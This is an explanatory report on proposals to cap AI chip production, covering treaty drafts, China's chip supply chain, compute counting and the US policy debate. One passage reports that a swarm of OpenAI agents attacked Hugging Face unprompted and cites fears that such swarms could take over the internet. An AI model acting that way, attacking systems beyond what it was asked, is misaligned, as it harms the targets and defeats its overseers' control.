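# Bringing China's Chip Industry Under a Cap on AI Chip Production

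## What a production cap would limit, and how China makes AI chips

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic behind modern AI models. Developers of the largest models link tens of thousands of them to train a model, then use more to run it for customers. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, manufactures most of them in Taiwan. China has its own supply chain of chip designers, factories, memory makers and toolmakers. It is years behind the foreign one, but depends on foreign suppliers a little less each year.

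A production cap is an agreed limit on AI chip production. The idea comes mostly from people who want governments to pause development of the most powerful AI systems and worry about chips accumulating during the pause. A cap that excluded China would let its factories keep making chips, so much of the argument depends on what those factories can produce.

### Why a pause might reach the factories

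Most pause proposals start with training and let chip production continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Factories could keep making chips if inspectors tracked new ones into monitored data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar regime. Under either plan, the stock of chips that could be used for banned training runs would keep growing.

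Researchers call this build-up a hardware overhang. A forum post, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, describes a case in which governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can train with far more computing power than before, and capabilities jump. The research group AI Impacts, in *Cruxes for overhang*, suggests measuring an overhang by how many factors of ten leading labs could immediately scale up their training.

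The worry became concrete in 2026 with Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group of the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the plan has the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030 while they keep building computing power, which grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, AI systems that could do AI research would improve one another on a vastly larger base of hardware. The forum version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that this runaway would go 25 times faster after a collapse in 2033 and about 600 times faster after one in 2040, so that a year's progress might take a couple of weeks in the first case and a day in the second. A commenter there objected that more hardware would not speed up every step, since an experiment that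 needs a week to give a result would still need a week. That is a good reason to distrust the multipliers, but it does little to rebut the claim that more hardware makes a collapse more dangerous.

The likely size of the overhang effect is unsettled. The forum post on other technologies reports finding no past cases of the pattern. AI Impacts leaves open whether a lab that resumed after a pause would catch up to where it would have been or only return to its old rate of growth. If the lab only returned to its old rate, a cap would achieve much less.

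Algorithms could also keep improving under a cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Over a five-year halt in chip production, that would compound to a factor of about 240 if research kept up its pace without new chips. They would therefore restrict AI research as well. The software entrepreneur Itay Knaan Harpaz, who proposes stopping chip production altogether in *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), answers that governments could lift the limit in small steps, so that the accumulated gains take effect slowly.

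Overhang is one reason to limit production. Another is breakout, a party's move from compliance to large-scale production or forbidden training before others can respond. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan leaves breakout times short because the chips already exist. They write that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the shorter warning time to keep today's AI services running.

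### Halt, rate limit and technology freeze

A production halt is a cap set at zero new AI chips. Knaan Harpaz wants one for data-centre chips, enforced through controls on the most advanced lithography machines and on manufacturing contracts. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes monitoring production instead, and banning all new AI chips only if monitoring and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Under a ban, inspectors would still have to visit factories to confirm that they had closed or made only other kinds of chip. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* goes further than a halt and calls for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them.

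A rate limit is a cap on the computing power that factories may produce in a year. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a simple version as a possible measure, in which inspectors visit chip factories and verify that they make no more than a set number of chips. A serious rate limit would have to count computing power, because a cap on chip numbers alone would reward manufacturers for making each chip more powerful. Plan A includes a related fallback for ordinary consumer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of phones and computers were on course to reach about twice today's level, governments might introduce tradable quotas, redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them, or do both.

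A technology freeze bars more advanced chips, memory or manufacturing processes but doesn't limit quantities. No such agreement exists. The closest example is the effect of American and allied export controls on China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, which cannot buy the newest lithography machines and so cannot move to finer processes as TSMC has. A pure freeze would still let SMIC build as many more factories of the present kind as it liked, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* credits the controls with limiting the quantity of China's advanced chips as well as their quality. The treaty commentary on the book's website gives a reason to be stricter about equipment than about chips: an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a factory may produce chips for many years, including after its government has left the treaty.

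No production cap is in force anywhere. Export controls restrict what foreign firms may sell to China, and China has not agreed to them. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist, and Astral Codex Ten says nobody expects Plan A to pass immediately.

### From an Ascend design to a finished package

A finished AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. One or more processor dies do the calculating, and stacks of memory beside them hold the data. The dies and memory sit on an interposer, a silicon base with dense copper wiring that carries data between them. Different firms make the pieces, using machines from other firms.

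| Stage | Chinese firms | Foreign counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba | Nvidia, AMD |
| Contract chipmaking | SMIC, Hua Hong | TSMC, Samsung |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT, XMC | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | TSMC |
| Chipmaking tools | AMEC, Naura, Hwatsing | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |

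Huawei, the telecommunications and smartphone company, is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it calls Ascend. The research organisation Epoch AI has analysed the design of this year's model, the Ascend 950. Its predecessor, the 910C, had two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, the share of dies without a fatal defect. Defects fall at random across a silicon wafer, so yield drops exponentially as dies get bigger. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those were usable, the same defect rate would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies usable. By the same arithmetic, about 18 per cent of 665-square-millimetre dies would be usable, and about 35 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies. However, smaller dies give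 each chip less computing power.

Huawei designs chips and relies on others to make them. According to *China Seeks to Triple AI Chip Capacity*, which relays a 2025 *Financial Times* report, new plants were being prepared specifically to serve Huawei. It was unclear who owned them, and Huawei told the newspaper that it had no plans for its own plants.

The design goes to SMIC, the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, which KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* ranks as the world's third-largest contract chipmaker. Hua Hong, the country's other large contract chipmaker, was once much smaller but has come close to the American firm GlobalFoundries in market value. A factory builds a processor die in layers. A deposition machine lays a thin film on the wafer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and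 an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. The cycle repeats dozens of times. Factories measure capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers they begin processing each month.

Lithography determines how fine a chip's pattern can be. The older method uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in its most capable machines, and the newer one uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. China can buy some DUV machines but no EUV machines. SMIC works around this with multipatterning, which splits one fine layer into several coarser exposures but slows the line and raises cost and the risk of error. Most Chinese-made AI chips come from the resulting 7-nanometre class of processes. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square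 millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's 7-nanometre lines are also in short supply within China, with fifteen firms competing for them, according to the headline of *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026).

Memory is the scarcer part for Huawei. A processor sits idle when data reach it too slowly. To avoid this, leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of thin layers of ordinary memory (DRAM) stacked right beside the processor, with thousands of tiny connections. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, began raising its HBM output only recently, and the smaller XMC makes far less. Until now Huawei has relied mainly on foreign HBM, either stockpiled before American controls took effect or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

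The shortage has shaped the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor die. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of HBM and moves 4 terabytes of data a second. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of slower memory and moves 1.6 terabytes a second, which suits the early stage of answering a query, when the chip computes a great deal and fetches relatively little data. Epoch AI infers from the timing and a purported photograph that the slower memory is probably the low-power type that CXMT already made in volume.

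China is strongest in packaging. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for the rest of the world for decades. Their importance is growing, because Huawei plans a fourfold gain in performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, planned for 2028, and SMIC's next process would add only about 20 per cent in density. The rest has to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes smaller dies and advanced packaging making up for the older process. Larger packages are riskier to make, because one bad joint can ruin everything already attached.

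Each of these firms depends on toolmakers. Among the Chinese ones, AMEC is best known for etching machines, Naura makes etching and deposition machines, and Hwatsing makes the polishers that flatten a wafer between steps. Much of the equipment in Chinese factories still comes from ASML and from American and Japanese suppliers. The United States has tightened its export controls on China in stages, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists controls on EUV and DUV lithography, HBM and packaging equipment. The controls have gaps. As of September 2025, Washington had not put CXMT on its Entity List, the register of foreign firms that need a licence to receive controlled American goods, and CXMT could still buy American chipmaking tools.

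### Counting in H100-equivalents

A rate limit needs a common unit because one Nvidia chip may do as much computing as several Ascends. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which measures a chip's processing power as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work, and the Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion. One 950DT therefore counts as about 0.51 H100e, and a million of them would use up roughly 500,000 H100e of a quota.

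The unit leaves out memory bandwidth and software. The 950PR has the same processor die as the 950DT and so counts the same, though its memory bandwidth is less than half as high. The 950DT's bandwidth is about level with the H100's. The older 910C, with its larger dies, counts for more than either version of the 950. Epoch AI's totals for 2026 imply about 0.8 H100e per 910C. Epoch AI also judges that Ascend chips fall further short of Nvidia's in use than on paper, because Huawei's programming tools are much less mature. A negotiator who wanted a generous quota could therefore defend several ways of counting.

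### Where the positions divide

People disagree about four questions when they argue over bringing China under a cap: how much China could make, whether outsiders can hold its output down, whether anyone could define and check limits on it, and what Beijing wants. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, but that output would matter more if Nvidia stopped producing. Whether outsiders can hold China's output down depends on how much its factories still need foreign machines and memory, and on how soon Chinese suppliers can replace them.

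Defining which chips a cap would cover is already difficult. The treaty commentary proposes to identify AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity, but Huawei's 950PR, which Epoch AI expects to make up half of the company's output this year, probably contains no HBM. China's wishes matter most if outside controls fail, because a cap would then need its consent. China would have to decide whether it prefers a limit that also binds Nvidia to the freedom to keep building.

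## The case for a joint cap that includes China

Nearly everyone who campaigns for a pause in AI development wants the United States and China to pause together. PauseAI, a non-profit that coordinates volunteer protest groups, writes in its *FAQ* that it wants an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. It argues elsewhere that countries won't risk their competitive advantage while others carry on training. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and quotes two prominent advocates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants major powers to declare themselves willing to stop, with enough of them doing so that no country falls behind by stopping. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, wants company leaders to agree to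 a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. A cap on chips raises the same problem. If Nvidia stopped production and Huawei did not, every new Ascend chip would narrow the American lead in computing power, which Alexander put at about tenfold in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025).

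PauseAI argues that China would want to join because a government so intent on control has more reason than most to fear a technology that nobody can control, and because China already regulates AI more strictly than almost any other country. Alexander adds that China is losing the race and so has a stronger incentive to stop it. A 2025 opinion piece in the South China Morning Post proposes a treaty between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump that would bind only when models came close to posing a global threat. Governments would then control computing power "on equal terms", in place of the hardware controls that Washington now imposes on China. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece published in the Washington Examiner ahead of Xi's September 2026 visit to Washington, asks Trump simply for a strong agreement to end the competition. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announces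 the Plan A scenario, also depends on both governments acting together, in this case to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

These are mostly arguments about training, and they apply poorly to chip production. A country that is behind gains when the leader stops training, because it can catch up. A limit on chip production could instead lock in a tenfold gap in computing power. Advocates of a joint cap therefore need to offer China more than a pause, and two groups have drafted treaty articles that show what the offer might look like.

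### Who would run the agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. They published their draft in November 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is the other text, and it comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It*. The two drafts share much of their wording and the same ban on large training runs, but differ on who decides.

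In the MIRI draft, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council, which others may join later. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Under the If Anyone Builds It treaty, a new International Superintelligence Agency would answer to a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five of the seats and elected countries the other ten, and most votes would need only a majority. China and the United States would each have one vote and no veto.

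The difference matters most when one side suspects the other of cheating. Both drafts provide for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The MIRI draft would let Beijing or Washington block inspections of its own sites. Under the other draft, a majority of the fifteen could send inspectors to a Chinese factory over Beijing's objection. Both governments would find the MIRI draft easier to sign, but it would give each less protection against cheating by the other.

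Taiwan, home to TSMC, needs separate treatment because Beijing claims it. Scher and colleagues model their solution on Taiwan's relationship to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the treaty but declares itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

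### What would happen to the chips

Both drafts treat existing chips the same way. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100e in declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, and 32 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs would exceed the threshold. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Each country would submit a register of its clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would be awkward for China, which would have to list hardware that the US had forbidden it to buy. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country.

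Both drafts would allow production of new AI chips to continue under monitoring. Under Article VI, which is nearly identical in the two texts, monitors would follow each AI chip from the making of its processor dies and high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging and assembly until it was installed in a declared facility. Production would stop only at factories where monitoring was not feasible or not yet in place, and it could resume once the monitors were satisfied.

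That exception is broader than it looks. Countries would get 120 days to gather up existing chips, but factories would get no such period. Read literally, Article VI would stop every AI chip line in the world on the first day, until monitors had approved it. The MIRI draft would also make that approval subject to a veto. Washington could keep SMIC's lines closed by rejecting the monitoring there, and Beijing could do the same to an American factory. Monitors may well be meant to be in place beforehand, but a Chinese negotiator would surely ask for a deadline.

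Only the MIRI draft includes a rate limit. Article VI, paragraph 7 allows the Executive Council to limit total annual production of AI chips, so that no country can build up enough capacity for a quick breakout. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. But the council needs consensus to set one. If the United States and China couldn't agree on a figure, factories could go on making as many chips as monitors could track. The paragraph also has no rule for dividing the total between countries, which is the most important question about any limit for China.

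Article VIII in both drafts comes close to a technology freeze. It restricts research into better chip designs and better methods of making AI chips, and a regulator would decide which work to ban and which to supervise. Scher and colleagues explain that monitoring is feasible largely because advanced chipmaking is so complex and concentrated, so they want to stop anyone from finding a simpler way. They also worry that more efficient chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide. The restriction would apply to everyone but affect countries differently. SMIC's processes already lag behind TSMC's, and a strict ban would keep them behind. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI as a drawback of their plan, but in chipmaking the plan would tend to preserve the lead of the United States and its partners.

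The proposed rules are stricter for chipmaking machines than for chips. Members could trade AI chips with a presumption of approval, but not the machines that make them. In the MIRI draft, every sale of those machines "within or between" member countries would need the council's consensus. So the Chinese toolmaker AMEC would need American consent to equip an AI chip line at SMIC, and Applied Materials would need Chinese consent to equip one in the United States. Today's export controls bind only one side. This rule would give Beijing a say over American factories that it has never had. In exchange, Washington would gain a say over the Chinese toolmakers that Beijing has been building up to escape American control.

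Countries that stayed out would face a presumption of denial on AI chips and the tools to make them, and members could sell them other advanced chips only with authorisation. Members would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against outsiders' development of superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft. Scher and colleagues would require a member that wanted to leave to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. China would get the right to keep its AI chip industry without other states acting against it. In return, it would risk losing SMIC's advanced lines if it left.

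### The premises behind the case

The case that China can be brought under a joint cap depends on four claims: the danger is shared, the supply chain is narrow, new factories are hard to hide, and China's output is still small enough to tally.

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to move governments. Some Chinese scientists agree. The South China Morning Post cites Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, who has said that AI poses a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. But Scher and colleagues concede that as of mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was concerned enough to stop. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in late 2025 that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would not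 accept being a year or two behind in models while they concentrate on robots, drones and factories.

Scher and colleagues reply that a government could support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment, misuse or the risk of war. These fears are more common among governments, but they are weaker support for a treaty. A government that fears its rival's AI might sign an agreement that reliably binds the rival, but if it doubts the agreement, the same fear gives it a reason to build faster. Believing that the technology is dangerous no matter who builds it doesn't give a government that reason, which is why advocates put so much weight on this belief.

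The claim that new factories are hard to hide is better supported. Scher and colleagues describe building the capacity to make AI chips as slow and conspicuous. To estimate how many people a ban on hardware research would have to reach, they count about a million employees at the main chip companies, including 20,000 at SMIC in 2023 and 208,000 at Huawei in 2024. Keeping that many people quiet would be difficult. Ownership and customers are easier to conceal, as the uncertainty over who owns Huawei's dedicated plants suggests. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that Huawei also obtained processor dies from TSMC through two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, and that the American authorities were slow to reveal it. So a cap could probably rely on outsiders noticing a new chip factory, but finding out what it made, and for whom, would take the inspections that the treaty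 provides for.

China's output is small beside Nvidia's, but outsiders don't have a reliable count of it. Rhodium Group reports that sources inside the American government put Huawei's annual capacity at 200,000 Ascend chips, while others projected 700,000 or more once they included the dies from TSMC. If each chip provided 0.8 H100e of compute, as the Ascend 910C does, the gap between those estimates would be at least 400,000 H100e. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a single cluster with a quarter of that compute could exceed their limit on training runs in about three hours. Access to SMIC's factories would correct the count for chips made after the agreement began, but the count of existing chips would depend on whether China's register was honest.

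### A chain built to avoid the chokepoints

The most important of the four claims is that the supply chain is narrow, because this is the drafters' main reason for thinking chip production could be monitored at all. The notes to Article VI on the If Anyone Builds It website describe a chain that depends on Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and two or three memory companies. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips come from one family of its processes, which probably runs in only two or three plants. The notes conclude that this chain would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret.

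All of this describes the supply chain outside China, and the notes on the website leave out China's own. Scher and colleagues use almost the same passage but concede that China has an emerging domestic supply chain which makes "some notable AI chips". They write that monitoring production seems quite feasible even with caveats like this, but they don't explain why.

An Ascend chip goes through almost none of the checkpoints that the notes describe. SMIC prints its circuits with DUV light, so monitoring every EUV machine in the world would not detect its production. The notes also suggest monitoring the production of high-bandwidth memory, but that would probably miss the Ascend 950PR. US export controls are partly responsible for this separate supply chain. As the Council on Foreign Relations points out, they bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at foreign factories such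 as TSMC's, which forces all Chinese production into plants inside China. Beijing is also encouraging the separation. It recently told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools from Chinese makers, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*.

Advocates of a joint cap can reply that China's supply chain is also narrow. It relies mainly on SMIC for processors and on CXMT for domestically made high-bandwidth memory, and both firms are under the same government. If that government agreed to admit monitors, SMIC might be no harder to watch than TSMC.

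But a narrow chain also gives outsiders leverage. When a country depends on ASML and TSMC, other governments can threaten to cut it off if it breaks the agreement. China is building its own chain to remove that threat, and some of the threat remains only because the chain isn't finished. Rhodium Group notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron were still servicing machines that SMIC relies on for its advanced chips. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s and says it will not give up making its own chips until then. A joint cap would let China keep making chips, but Beijing would have to open its most strategic industry to foreign inspectors and perhaps stop improving it.

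The narrow supply chain shows that monitors could watch China's factories if Beijing let them in. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing would let them in, or that other countries could make it keep its word. Scher and colleagues warn that supply-chain bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement is delayed. The argument therefore supports negotiating soon more than it proves that China can be brought in.

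### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues believe their plan would have worked technically if governments had adopted it at publication, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They accept that verification could leak sensitive information, that the restrictions would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that a government could join the agreement and still run a secret project. World leaders might then have to choose between trusting a treaty that a rival was breaking and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

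Because no government is ready to sign the whole text, they sketch a path in stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and the location of their data centres. They would negotiate over chip production only in the third stage, and the monitoring would begin in the fourth. The scenario has no dates, and China's dependence on foreign suppliers would be shrinking throughout.

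The If Anyone Builds It treaty makes more modest claims. It says that its drafters are not policymakers and not well versed in international law, that its thresholds are best guesses, and that governments would probably spread its provisions over several treaties. It leaves the definitions of an AI chip and an AI chip factory to unwritten annexes. Neither draft estimates how many chips China, or any other country, could make in a year.

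## The case that a cap would hand China the advantage

The main objection to a cap is that a limit China ignored would hold back only the United States, which the treaty drafters accept is ahead. Two camps make this argument but want different policies. President Donald Trump rejects any slowdown, arguing that China would carry on. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wants a slowdown that lasts no longer than the American lead, and wants to protect that lead by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them.

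Both men were arguing about how fast companies should improve AI models, not about chip factories. Their arguments need some adapting to apply to a production cap, and parts of them become weaker.

### Trump's rejection of any slowdown

Trump was responding to Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on Saturday 12 September. On Sunday he said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). On Monday he called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The commentator Elliot Leavy sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI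 czar, says the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". The non-profit 80,000 Hours quotes Sacks and disagrees with him in *China's AI runs on American chips*.

Trump has not rejected every safety measure. In November, Amodei (2026) praised the White House in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump is also more willing to sell chips to China than Amodei's camp is. His administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 in July 2025 and the more powerful H200 that December, but kept the newer Blackwell chips off limits (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*).

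His argument assumes that China would refuse a limit or cheat on it. That is plausible if the United States stopped alone, but almost nobody proposes that. A joint cap would not exist if China refused it, so the objection to one has to be about cheating. Other governments might also refuse. According to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026), European governments said in September that halting AI was not an option.

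Chinese AI might also slow down without any agreement if American AI did. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American labs so closely. Chinese labs train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and copy efficiency gains that American labs have already proven. Suppose following closely saves them six months. If American labs then held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. mtslive's *America First* similarly argues that the United States could slow down on its own.

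This reply works well for models but poorly for chips, because SMIC does not need new Nvidia chips to run its production lines. If TSMC stopped making AI chips tomorrow, SMIC could keep producing at the same rate.

Trump's argument also depends on how quickly China's chip output could grow. The months that Sacks counts are misleading here because they measure the gap between models, and the gap in computing power is much wider. 80,000 Hours puts it at about 16 to 1, and Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. At that rate, China would need many years to catch up with an American industry that had stopped. A halt at Nvidia would also hurt China directly, because smugglers would have only existing chips left to divert. Feith cites a median estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's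 computing power through 2025.

ChinaTalk examines a case similar to a production cap, in which the government restricts what AI companies can use, including computing power. It concludes that this would reduce the American lead substantially but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. Alexander's figures in Astral Codex Ten allow a rough estimate of the loss. He equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years of progress. If that relation is logarithmic, halving the American advantage in computing power would take about four to seven months off a lead of six or seven months.

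The last assumption is that losing to China is worse than the danger a pause is meant to address. "Whoever wins AI, wins" is true only if the winner keeps control of what it has built. Scher and colleagues dispute this, arguing that superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built. Trump has mostly questioned the motives of people who make that argument. His conclusion follows fairly easily if the danger is small, but if it is large, being first is no protection, and arguments about Huawei's output won't settle the matter.

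His slogan also treats AI as one race. The education writer Stefan Bauschard objects in *The Race to What?* (2026) that one country might have the best model while the other has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Alexander thinks China is betting on that kind of lead by accepting weaker models and concentrating on robots, drones and factories. If China is right, a lead in computing power matters less than Trump supposes, and the United States would give up less by accepting a cap.

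### A slowdown no longer than the American lead

Amodei wants to slow down for two reasons. AI systems have begun to help build their successors, and he fears that progress will outrun anyone's ability to control it. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 without being asked to. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

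Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had. First, evaluators would work inside each AI company, which Anthropic has already agreed to. Companies in democratic countries would then adopt common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". In November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI was infeasible and undesirable. A halt to chip production would not fit that view, though a generous limit on the rate of production might.

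Amodei also sets a limit on how far democracies should slow down. In Bauschard's summary, they can slow only by the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Slowing by more could let the Chinese projects pull ahead. To protect the lead, Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

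Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, but if the current lead is six or seven months, his rule allows only about half a year. The restrictions on China could supply some of the rest. ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months suggests that the lead would roughly double if Chinese labs could no longer follow closely. That is the most he could expect, because Chinese labs also learn from published research and conversation, which export controls can't stop. So a good part of the slowdown Amodei wants has to come from weakening China first.

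### The case for denial in Congress

Three witnesses before Congress have made a more detailed case than Amodei for denying China chips and chipmaking tools. They focus on how to keep China behind, and one of them openly wants faster progress in the United States.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on American technology controls in government, calls chipmaking tools the most decisive leverage the United States has over China. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that nobody can make advanced chips without tools from the United States and its allies, and that China finds these tools unusually hard to copy. He puts controls on tools first because withholding chips works only while China cannot make them itself. He wants to ban the sale to anyone in China of any tool capable of advanced production. He also wants the Netherlands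 and Japan to match American rules, and wants Washington to apply its own rules to their exports until they do.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he describes chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant factor the United States can control in keeping China from closing the gap. He urged the administration not to allow sales of chips like the H200, which it approved the same month. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that the United States should "innovate aggressively at home" while denying China chips, tools and rented computing power. Amodei and Chhabra both speak for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than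 agreement between independent sources would be.

Feith rejects the common objection that controls push China to build its own industry. He says that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before the current restrictions. He infers that easing them would help China's chipmakers. Whether controls on tools can hold back Chinese production for long is a separate dispute.

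### How well the premises hold up

Chhabra is the most pessimistic about China's good faith. He says the Communist Party does not seek coexistence with the United States. He thinks it wants a deal in which America supplies advanced technology while Beijing rations minerals, but only until China can make the technology itself. This suggests that Beijing might comply with a cap while it is behind and leave once SMIC no longer needs foreign tools.

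China's record of evading American controls seems to support him. Feith cites estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. But China never agreed to those controls, so its evasion is weak evidence of how it would treat a limit that also bound the United States. Chhabra's worry about the end of the deal also applies to his own policy. Denying China chips and tools works only until China can make them, and an agreement might at least put inspectors in SMIC's factories before then.

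Judging by this camp's own figures, China seems unable to catch up on chip output by itself. Amodei wrote in a July 2026 letter that China's limited production meant it could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, according to *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026). Chhabra told senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that their makers probably produced about a hundred times as many. McGuire fears that if the tool controls fail, China could make all the advanced chips it needs.

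These figures support a cap more than they support the witnesses' case against letting China catch up. If Chinese output is that small, the United States and its partners could stop making AI chips for quite a while before China caught up, provided that the tool controls held. Amodei's rule would then allow a longer limit on chips than on models, since the lead in chips is longer. The rule would be hard to apply, however, because a limit tied to the size of the lead needs a running estimate of China's output, and American officials have struggled to agree on one even for Huawei. The limit would end too early if the estimate were too high, and China could take the lead unnoticed if it were too low.

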